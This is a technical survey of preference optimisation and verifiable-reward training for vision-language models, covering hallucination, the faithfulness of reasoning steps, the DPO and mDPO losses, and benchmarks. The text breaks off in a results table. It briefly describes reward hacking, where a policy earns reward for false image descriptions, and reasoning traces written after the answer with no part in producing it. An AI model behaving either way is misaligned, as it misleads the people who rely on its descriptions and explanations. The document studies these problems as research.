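# Reinforcement learning for vision-language models: preference optimisation, checkable rewards and the fidelity of reasoning steps

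## What is a vision-language model, and when is a reasoning step true to the image?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and scanned forms, and answer questions about screenshots or medical scans. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some steps in the trace describe the image, and others draw conclusions from that description.

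Developers first train a model on a large body of text and images (pretraining), then shape it with further training. Preference optimisation trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Verifiable-reward training is reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer and sets the reward. In their simplest forms, both methods score a response mainly by its final answer. A radiologist who reads a model's reasoning steps to see why it reported a fracture also needs those steps to describe the scan correctly and the answer to have come from them.

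### From pixels to tokens

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, called a vector, so an image must also be converted into vectors before the model can use it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, divides the usual design into a visual encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors.

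Researchers have built many reasoning models on top of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), its encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. A small network then joins every block of four neighbouring patches into one visual token, a vector of the same width as the vectors for text. Each token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels, and an image of 896 by 896 pixels yields 4,096 patches and 1,024 tokens. Google's Gemma 3 compresses images further. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it divides an image of that size into the same 4,096 patches but produces only 256 tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels. If the encoder loses detail at this stage, the language model cannot recover it by reasoning for longer, unless it has a tool for zooming in on the original.

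The visual tokens then join the question in the model's input. In Qwen2.5-VL, they enter the language model's context like the vector of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Newer models use variations of this scheme. Qwen3-VL keeps the three modules and also feeds features from intermediate layers of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3.5, from 2026, was trained on mixed text, images and video from the start, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the same insertion of visual tokens into the text.

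Text comes out one token at a time. If $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $q$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the response, the model assigns the response the probability

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid v,q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid v, q, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. By the time it writes the answer, its input contains the image, the question and the whole trace. The formula doesn't fix how much each of these affects the answer. A model could derive the answer from the visual tokens and ignore its own trace, rely on the trace and ignore the image, or use only the wording of the question.

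### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes how developers collect prompts with desirable responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. The Qwen team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on about two million examples, half of them text only. It also sampled reasoning traces from an intermediate version of the model and kept those whose answers matched the known ones. The team warned that even these traces may contain steps that ignore or misread the image. It added filters to check the steps but still described the problem as an ongoing challenge. The team then trained the model with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It froze the vision encoder in both stages, so this training changed how the rest of the model uses visual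 features.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the vocabulary with a thermostat. The thermostat's policy is the rule that decides whether to switch the heater on at a given room temperature. It receives a reward of one whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and it learns a policy that brings more reward through trial and error. For a language model, the policy is the model, the prompt corresponds to the room temperature, and the action is normally the entire response. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training. Each rollout usually receives one reward, so a 300-token reasoning trace and its one-token answer share a single score.

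The score can come from a reward model trained to predict human preferences or from a program that compares the answer with a known solution. Algorithms differ in how they use scores to update the model. For example, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each rollout's score with those of other rollouts for the same question.

A policy that pursues reward without restraint can drift into text that scores well and is otherwise poor. The common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. Training then maximises

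$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt with its image, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) writes it as the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Suppose the policy gives some response a probability of 0.02 where the reference model gave it 0.01. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so with $\beta = 0.1$ that response pays a penalty of about 0.07. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty has no term for the truth of a description, and if the reference model already described images carelessly,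 staying near it preserves the carelessness.

### Hallucination and the language prior

A hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support. *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) distinguishes hallucinated objects, such as a cup that is not there, from hallucinated attributes, such as a blue cup described as red, and hallucinated relations, such as a cup beside a laptop described as on top of it.

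The same false sentence can have different causes. One is the language prior, which is what a model would predict from text alone. *HalLoc* (2025) expresses this as an inequality, $P(A_{\mathrm{hal}} \mid Q) > P(A \mid Q)$, meaning that the hallucinated answer is likelier than the right one given only the question $Q$. Asked the colour of the banana in a photograph of an unripe one, a model that makes little use of the image will tend to answer "yellow". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) contrasts this failure, where expectations override the visual evidence, with failures of perception, where the model misinterprets a complicated picture. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) distinguishes another cause, the presuppositions of the prompt. The question "What is in the fourth cup?" can lead a model to describe a fourth cup even if there isn't one. The cause matters for training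 because a better image encoder will do little for a model that barely uses the encoder's output.

### Grounding, consistency and causal faithfulness

Hallucination research has mostly examined captions and final answers. In a reasoning trace, a false description can also cause errors in later steps. Stepwise fidelity is an umbrella term for how far the steps of a trace are true to the image, follow from one another and lead to the answer. Researchers use a confusing range of names for these three parts.

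*Visual grounding* is whether a step's claims about the image are true. It applies only to steps that make such claims. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) call these perception steps in *Journey Before Destination* and distinguish them from reasoning steps, which work on facts already stated. The step "two and one make three" makes no claim about the image, so a mistake in it would be an error of arithmetic, not grounding.

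*Answer consistency* is whether the trace's conclusion matches the answer the model gives. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, call it logical consistency and point out that a trace can be consistent without being grounded, and vice versa. Many other researchers call it "faithfulness", including Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, who say they use the word in a weaker sense than research on explaining models does.

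In the stronger sense, a trace is *causally faithful* if the written steps produced the answer, so that changing them would change it. A model can instead settle on an answer first and then write a perfectly consistent trace that leads to it but played no part in producing it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual reference, defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. It separates this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and argues for measuring faithfulness by degrees. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a search for counterexamples will nearly always succeed, and a yes-or-no standard would reject nearly every explanation.

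*LIFT* (2025) gives a narrower definition that an experimenter can test directly. To score a step, the experimenter alters it and compares how probable the model's answer is after each version of the trace:

$$\text{score of a step} = \log \frac{P(\text{answer, given the question and the original trace})}{P(\text{answer, given the question and the altered trace})}.$$

A score of zero means the answer's probability did not change, and a higher score means the step had more influence on the answer. The two definitions differ slightly. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, note that testing whether the text constrains the answer does not show whether the text reflects the computation inside the model.

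Some labels cover more than one of these properties. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "perceptual faithfulness" for grounding. Its "behavioral faithfulness" covers two separate properties, agreement with the model's output and reflection of its decision process. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (Rahman et al., 2026) uses nearly the same phrase for a property that includes grounding. Two papers can therefore report "faithfulness" scores that measure almost unrelated properties.

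### An example with three cups

An image shows three cups on a desk, and the question is how many cups there are. Trace A reads, "Two on the desk, one on the shelf, so three." Trace B reads, "Three, but one is a bowl, so two." Both traces then give 3 as the final answer, even though the reasoning in trace B concludes that there are two.

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes |
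| Visual grounding | 0 of 2 claims true | 1 of 2 claims true |
| Answer consistency | Yes | No |

A reward for the answer alone gives traces A and B the same score. In trace A, both claims about the picture are false (taking "two" to mean exactly two), but they add up to three, which is the correct answer. Trace B starts from a true count, wrongly calls one cup a bowl, concludes that there are two cups, and still answers 3. Trace B therefore scores higher on grounding, and trace A on consistency. A trace can also be grounded and consistent but give the wrong answer. For example, "one on the left, one in the middle, one on the right, so four", followed by the answer 4, describes the image correctly and gives an answer that matches its conclusion, but the last step does not follow from the others.

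The grounding scores depend on what we count. The table treats the conclusions, "so three" and "so two", as inferences and leaves them out. If we count them as claims about the image, each trace has one true claim in three, so both get the same score. If we score whole sentences instead, and one false claim makes a sentence false, both traces score zero.

The table omits causal faithfulness because readers cannot tell from a trace's text whether the written reasoning produced the answer. Trace A might have led the model to its answer, or the model might have counted three cups from the visual tokens and written the part about the shelf without using it to reach the answer. In trace B, the conclusion evidently did not determine the answer, but the opening "three" may have.

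### How researchers measure these properties

Researchers usually measure grounding with a judge model, a second model that scores the trace step by step. Uppaal and colleagues have the judge first write a detailed description of the image. It then splits the trace into steps, labels each one as perception or reasoning, and marks the perception steps as faithful or unfaithful to the image. They checked several candidate judges against two human annotators. Kancheti and colleagues have their judge check each sentence that makes a visual claim and report the share of these sentences that are accurate.

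The judge is also a vision-language model with its own language prior, so it may accept a detail that is plausible but false. A mistake in its preliminary description can carry over into its labels for many steps. Scoring a trace by its share of true claims also ignores omissions and gives every claim the same weight, so adding a correct but irrelevant claim, such as the colour of the desk, can raise the score.

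Li and colleagues use more specialised tools. A language model extracts the objects that each step mentions, one network estimates whether each object is present, and an object detector tries to locate it. This avoids using a general-purpose model to judge each step, but it checks only whether the objects are in the image. If the cup photograph included an empty shelf, trace A would pass, because the cups, desk and shelf would all be present.

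Whether steps follow from one another is a separate matter, and judges can miss faults there too. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests for this using mathematical solutions in which human annotators approved every step. It rewrites one step in the middle so that it sounds plausible but does not follow, then checks whether a judge detects the error.

Answer consistency is easier to measure. A judge model receives the trace and the answer and decides whether the trace's conclusion matches the answer. Zhao and colleagues use a text-only language model as the judge, as do Kancheti and colleagues, who instruct theirs to ignore whether the trace is right about the image. Trace A passes this test, and so does any explanation that a model composed after choosing its answer. If a trace switches between two conclusions, the judge must decide which one counts.

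A judge cannot establish causal faithfulness just by reading an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argued this about human raters, who can assess only how plausible an explanation looks, and the argument applies equally to a judge model. The alternative is to change something and see whether the answer changes.

An experimenter can alter the image, for instance by removing a cup. If the answer stays at 3, the model was not relying on that part of the image. If it drops to 2, the answer depends on the image, but the image may have influenced it without going through the written steps. Altering the trace tests the steps themselves. Jia and Mu, working with text-only models, change one step, remove everything after it and make the model continue from there. The model may follow the error to a wrong answer, ignore it, or correct it. Ignoring or correcting the error leaves the answer unchanged,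 although a model that corrects a step has used it. Zhao and colleagues plant a misleading caption in the prompt or a wrong opening thought in the trace.

Some newer systems insert zoomed-in crops of the image into the reasoning trace, so an experimenter can alter either the text or the crops. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduce mistakes into the text or swap each crop for one from elsewhere in the image, then compare average accuracy before and after. They describe the method as a diagnostic probe and do not claim strict causal identification. Average accuracy misses a switch from one wrong answer to another, and gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

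Editing text has another weakness, described by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* When an edited step changes the answer, the model may simply be responding to the altered text, which shows little about how it reached its original answer. They instead leave the text unchanged and replace the model's internal activations at the step with activations from a run in which that step came out differently. They count a success only if the answer changes to the one the substituted step implies. This test is stricter, but it requires access to the model's internals and a task in which the experimenter can work out the implied answer beforehand. Their task was looking up made-up facts in a text, without images.

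## How does preference optimisation work when the input includes an image?

Preference optimisation starts from comparisons in which a person or a program marks the better of two answers to the same question about the same image. The original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to predict these judgements. Most recent work on vision-language models uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without that separate model.

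### Learning a reward from comparisons

RLHF has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model on human comparisons, and reinforcement learning that uses the model's scores as the reward, with the usual KL penalty.

The reward model reads the image $v$, the question $q$ and an answer $y$, and returns a single number, $r(v,q,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two of these numbers into a probability that people will prefer the first answer:

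$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(v,q,y_w) - r(v,q,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one response leads by 1, the probability that it is preferred is 73%, and a lead of 3 raises this to 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

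In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied this recipe to LLaVA, an open vision-language model that many later studies also build on. They described the result, LLaVA-RLHF, as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers for about $3,000. They were told to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if the two tied. The reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned vision-language model with a new final layer that produced a score instead of text.

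This copy inherited the original's weaknesses, and in early experiments it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. A policy trained with this reward model can earn reward for false descriptions, which is a form of reward hacking.

Sun and colleagues responded by giving the reward model extra text about each image, both in training and when it scored answers. This text was five captions from the COCO image dataset or, for some questions, explanations written by annotators. The team also penalised wrong answers to questions with a known solution, and they penalised length because RLHF tended to make answers longer and the longer answers contained more hallucinations.

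The captions help the reward model only with details they include. If five captions of a street scene all mention the bus but not its route number, the reward model must still get the number from the image.

### From the reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model and the sampling of new answers during training. They worked with text, but the derivation carries over to images if $v$ joins the question as part of the input. It begins with the objective from the previous section, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is

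$$\pi^*(y\mid v,q) = \frac{1}{Z(v,q)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid v,q)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(v,q,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e$, about 2.7, times what it was under the reference model. The term $Z(v,q)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which would take far too long to compute.

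Solving the same equation for the reward gives

$$r(v,q,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid v,q)} + \beta\log Z(v,q).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair have the same image and question, so they have the same $Z$, and it cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one pair:

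$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid v,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid v,q)}\right).$$

The two logarithms, called log-ratios, measure how much more likely each answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model. The expression inside $\sigma$ is called the margin. The table shows three worked cases with $\beta = 0.1$.

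| | Log-ratio of preferred answer | Log-ratio of rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Preferred answer gains probability | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Preferred answer loses probability | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

In the second row, the preferred answer is about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start. In the third, its probability has fallen by almost two thirds. The training loss is the same in both rows because the rejected answer's probability has fallen even further in the third.

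The third row is possible because the two answers share the model's parameters. Each update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, but the push against the rejected answer can also lower the preferred one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and study where the lost probability goes. In one experiment they trained OLMo-1B, a small text-only model, on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose.

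Their analysis traces displacement to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. This is a concern for training on images because many datasets pair a correct description with a copy that differs in a few words. However, shared wording did not predict displacement well in their experiments, so such pairs may not cause it.

### How the loss can fall without the image

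The image appears in all four probabilities in the DPO loss, but the policy can lower the loss without using it. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, show this by splitting the policy's preference between two answers into a text part and an image part:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi(y_l\mid v,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid q)}{\pi(y_l\mid q)}}_{\text{text part}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi(y_w\mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid v,q)}{\pi(y_l\mid q)}}_{\text{image part}}.$$

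Here $\pi(y\mid q)$ is the probability of an answer given the question alone. The text part is the preference the model would have without seeing the image, and the image part is what the image adds. DPO rewards growth in the sum of the two parts. In the table, the gap between the log-ratios grew by 5, and the loss would be 0.47 whether all of that growth came from the text part or the image part.

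Suppose a dataset has many photographs of unripe bananas, because models tend to get those wrong. In every pair, "the banana is green" is the preferred answer and "the banana is yellow" is the rejected one. The policy can lower the loss on all of these pairs by favouring "green" whenever a question mentions a banana, but it will then be wrong about ripe ones. Adding equally many photographs of ripe bananas, with the preferences reversed, would remove this shortcut. Real preference data may contain less obvious cues, such as more cautious wording in the preferred answers.

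Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested whether the images contribute anything to training. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, a test of 96 questions about images, the version trained without images scored about the same or slightly better.

So the model could also learn from the text whatever DPO taught it that the benchmark could measure. The experiment used one small model and one small benchmark, and similar scores do not prove that the two versions learned the same thing. Feng and colleagues found a related pattern inside LLaVA. They compared the model's internal representations of 200 samples, made up of original images and versions with important parts masked out. The representations of the two groups largely overlapped, both before and after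 DPO. This overlap is weaker evidence than a change in answers, because a plot of the representations may hide differences that the model uses.

### Damaged images and an anchor

Wang and colleagues added two terms to the loss. The first keeps the preferred answer fixed and changes the image. It pairs the intact image $v$ with a damaged one, $v^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid v,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid v^-,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid v^-,q)}\right).$$

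If the policy learns to favour "green" regardless of the image, both log-ratios rise equally, so the margin stays at zero and this loss stays at 0.69. The loss falls only if the answer gains more probability with the intact image than with the damaged one. For the damaged image, Wang and colleagues used a random crop of less than 20% of the original. Unrelated images worked less well, which they attribute to the model telling them apart from the originals too easily.

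The second term, the anchor, deals with the falling probability of preferred answers, which Wang and colleagues also observed when training on images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid v,q)} - \delta\right).$$

By default $\delta$ is zero. In the earlier table, the anchor adds 0.60 to the loss in the second row and 0.74 in the third, so training favours the case where the preferred answer gains probability. Because the anchor is only a penalty, a preferred answer can still lose probability if that reduces the other terms enough. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss, the image term and the anchor. When Wang and colleagues removed one term at a time, they found that the image term mattered more for hallucination than the anchor.

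*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in the image term. DPO can drop $Z$ because both answers share an image. The two sides of the image term have different images, so $Z(v,q)$ and $Z(v^-,q)$ differ, and an exact derivation would add $\beta\log\big(Z(v,q)/Z(v^-,q)\big)$ to the margin. If that quantity were −0.5, a computed margin of 0.5 would mean a true margin of zero. The image term can still make a policy more sensitive to the image, but it doesn't follow exactly from the preference model that justifies DPO.

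They also object to negative images that differ too much from the original. Retrieved or newly generated images often have a different style or background, and the model can use those differences to tell the images apart without checking the detail in question. Crops have a similar weakness, since the model could learn to recognise cropping itself.

Deng and colleagues address both problems by making small, local edits to images and placing the original and edited images in the same input. An added instruction specifies which image the model should answer about, and switching it to the other image swaps the preferred and rejected answers. Because both answers now share one input, $Z$ cancels again. Users normally supply a single image, so the method also trains on single images and uses the two-image preferences to guide that training. Most of the 19,453 edited examples change attributes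 or the presence of objects, and only 828 change a relation between objects.

Feng and colleagues instead apply several random masks of equal size to each image and keep the damaged version that is least similar to the original, as measured by CLIP, a widely used image encoder. This tends to remove something important to the scene as a whole, but it may miss the small object that the question is about.

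### How the pairs are made

A model can learn only from the differences between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao et al., 2023) describes how hard it is to rank long answers as wholes. One answer may get the objects right but misread a clock, while the other does the reverse, and annotators then disagree about which is better. Even a clear ranking does not indicate the correct time.

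They therefore asked people to correct only the false parts of a model's answer. The corrected text became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. The first dataset had about 1,400 prompts, and its answers averaged about 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects made up 41% of the corrections, positions 20% and numbers 17%. The pairs contain errors that the model really made, along with the right replacements. But they take human labour to produce, and they contain little information about relevant details that an answer left out.

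Model feedback is cheaper. For *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample several answers from the model with the same image, prompt and settings, changing only the random seed. The answers then share a style, so the differences between them lie more in their content. The scoring has four steps:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims, such as "the clock reads around 11:20".
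2. It turns each claim into a yes-or-no question.
3. An open vision-language model answers each question, and the method counts the claims for which "no" is likelier than "yes".
4. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one.

Human judgements agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 66.7% when the labelling model judged whole answers. The procedure repeats during training with new answers from the updated policy, so that the pairs reflect its current errors. True claims don't raise an answer's score, so a short and empty answer could beat a longer, more informative one. To counter this, the team filters the pairs so that preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length. In one version the model labels its own answers, so any error it makes consistently, both in describing an image and in answering questions about it, will carry over into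 the labels.

An object detector can replace the labelling model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) sample two answers and compute, for each, the share of mentioned objects that the detector did not find. An answer that mentions five objects, one of them absent, scores 0.2. The answer with the lower score becomes the preferred one, and the method discards ties. This produced 70,000 pairs for one model and 77,000 for another without human labels. But the detector recognises only a fixed list of object types, and the score, like Li and colleagues' grounding check, covers only whether objects are present.

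Other methods manufacture the rejected answer. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes POVID, which treats 17,000 existing answers as preferred and uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, to create rejected versions by adding plausible errors. For example, GPT-4V added fishing poles to a description of two men in a small boat. Some examples contain written reasoning, which GPT-4V also changes, sometimes without changing the final answer. Those pairs are unusual because DPO can use them to train the model to prefer better reasoning steps even when both final answers are correct.

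POVID treats the existing answers as ground truth, but they come from a dataset that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote from captions and object locations. Sun and colleagues found some statements in it that the images do not support. The errors POVID inserts may also differ from those the trained model would make.

A second stage of POVID therefore triggers the model's own errors. It adds enough noise to the image to obscure details, but not so much that a person couldn't recognise the scene. At each position in the preferred answer, the model then predicts the next word from the noisy image and the preferred words so far. In one example, the text mentions a knife and the image shows a plate. With the right amount of noise, "fork" becomes more likely than "plate" because knives and forks often appear together in text. These predictions form another rejected answer, which the method regenerates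 as the model changes during training. Too much noise makes the method fail because the model begins to predict "pixel".

Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, create a different kind of rejected answer for each of three causes of hallucination. For poor use of visual detail, they make the model answer using only the visual tokens it paid least attention to. For long answers, they remove the last two sentences of a good description and have the model continue, repeating this to accumulate errors. For misleading prompts, they put a false statement about the image before the question and keep the wrong answer that results. This third set trains the model not to accept false presuppositions, which corrected descriptions alone may not cover.

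Preference pairs can also come from two versions of the same content. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) trains models to read text rendered as an image. The preferred answer is the model's response to the ordinary text, and the rejected answer is its response to the image. This method needs no outside labels, but it works only where the image has an exact equivalent in words.

### Giving credit to segments and tokens

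Standard DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If a correction changes three words out of sixty, most of the sum comes from unchanged words. The log-probabilities of the words before the first correction cancel because they are the same in both answers, but those of the unchanged words after it do not, because each token's probability depends on the text before it.

RLHF-V gives corrected segments more weight. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average,

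$$\log\pi(y\mid v,q) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{unchanged tokens}}\log p(y_i) + \gamma\sum_{\text{corrected tokens}}\log p(y_i)\right],$$

where each $p(y_i)$ is the token's probability given the image, the question and the earlier tokens, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. Take an answer of 64 tokens with 8 corrected. Equal weights give the corrections 12.5% of the total weight. With $\gamma = 5$, they get 40 parts in 96, or about 42%. Dividing by $N$ keeps an answer's length from changing its score.

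*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combines several levels in a single loss. It keeps the ordinary DPO term for the whole answer and adds a segment term like the one in RLHF-V and an image term like mDPO's, with a noisy image as the damaged one. A fourth term adds up, token by token, the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's predictions along each of the two answers.

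For its segment term, CHiP finds the changed text automatically by marking any sequence of more than two tokens that appears in the rejected answer but not in the preferred one. This suits the RLHF-V data, where people mostly changed false statements. With two freely written answers, the same rule would also mark harmless differences in wording as hallucinations. The token term measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so it has no information about whether a statement is true.

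*DA-DPO* (2026) instead adjusts the weight of each whole pair to account for its difficulty, because DPO on images tends to overfit when the preference data are unbalanced.

Other methods give extra weight to the tokens that depend most on the image. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that this strengthens what a model already does well. In their example, an image shows men and ships, and the model responds strongly to the men but hardly at all to the ships. The weighting then trains the model more on "men" and less on "ships", although it needs to improve on "ships".

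The method looks for tokens where the language prior outweighs the evidence from a clear image. It first blurs the image and records the model's most likely next token, which tends to reflect the language prior. It then returns to the clear image and subtracts the correct token's logit (the score a model converts into a probability) from the recorded token's logit. The difference is the uncertainty, and a high value means the clear image has not overcome the prior. Suppose the preferred answer has "plate", but the model's top prediction from the blurred image is "fork". If "fork" has a logit of 6 and "plate" a logit of 4 with the clear image, the uncertainty is 2. This differs from the confidence a model states in its answers.

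The method uses this number differently in the two answers. In the preferred answer, it selects the tokens whose scores change least when the image is blurred, and gives them more weight the more uncertain the model is about them, up to $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a setting. Words such as "the" also depend little on the image, but the model usually predicts them correctly, so its uncertainty is low and their weight rises less.

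The method selects the tokens in the rejected answer that depend most on the image and reduces the penalty on those with high uncertainty, using weights as low as $1-\alpha$. A rejected answer usually contains both true and false statements, and penalising them all equally could weaken visual knowledge the model already has. The weights multiply the policy's log-probabilities in the DPO loss, but not the reference model's.

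The uncertainty still comes from the model in training, so part of Zhang and colleagues' objection to sensitivity weights applies to their own method. If the model makes the same mistake with a clear image and a blurred one, the method can detect it only in the preferred answer, where the correct word is available for comparison. In the rejected answer, a word may depend strongly on the image because the model has misread the image, and the method would then reduce the penalty on a hallucination.

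## Does preference optimisation reduce hallucination, and does it reach the reasoning steps?

Preference optimisation makes vision-language models name fewer absent objects when they describe images, sometimes after training on only a few thousand preference pairs. There is less evidence that it reduces other kinds of error, and very little that it reduces errors in reasoning steps, because the usual benchmarks score descriptions and short answers.

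### What the benchmarks count

For Object HalBench, researchers have a model describe 300 photographs and compare the objects it names with annotations of what each photograph contains. They report two scores, both called CHAIR. The response-level score is the share of descriptions that name at least one absent object, and the object-level score is the share of named objects that are absent. If a model names four objects in one description, one of them absent, and six in another, all present, its response-level score is 50% and its object-level score is 10%. A longer description has more chances to include an absent object, so the response-level score tends to rise with length.

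AMBER has two parts. In the first, a model describes 1,004 images, and researchers measure both hallucination and coverage, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. A model that named one obvious object per image would have an excellent hallucination score but very low coverage. The second part has more than 14,000 yes-or-no questions about whether objects are present, what they look like and how they relate to each other.

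Every POPE question has the form "Is there a dog in the image?" Accuracy counts hallucinated objects (a wrong "yes") and missed objects (a wrong "no") equally. In the hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture, so a model that relies on its language prior will tend to answer "yes".

MMHal-Bench has more varied questions. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, and a grade below 3 counts as a hallucination. Because there are only 96 questions, one answer moves the hallucination rate by about a percentage point.

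### Results from RLHF-V to UE-DPO

RLHF-V (2023), which trained on human corrections to about 1,400 answers, was an early success. In the mDPO paper, Wang and colleagues list RLHF-V's response-level score on Object HalBench as 12.2%, against 46.3% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which they give as its base model. They took these figures from another paper and mark them as not directly comparable with their own results.

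RLHF-V and mDPO (2024) are now used mostly as baselines. Newer methods include CHAIR-DPO (Compagnoni and colleagues), which uses an object detector to make preference pairs, and UE-DPO (Zhang and colleagues), which weights tokens. The table gives each team's reported response-level scores on Object HalBench, in per cent.

| Method | Base model | Pairs | Before training | After plain DPO | After the method |
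|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO (2024) | Bunny-v1.0-3B | 10,000 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 27.0 |
| mDPO (2024) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10,000 | 54.7 | 49.0 | 35.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO (2025) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70,000 | 47.4 | – | 8.6 |
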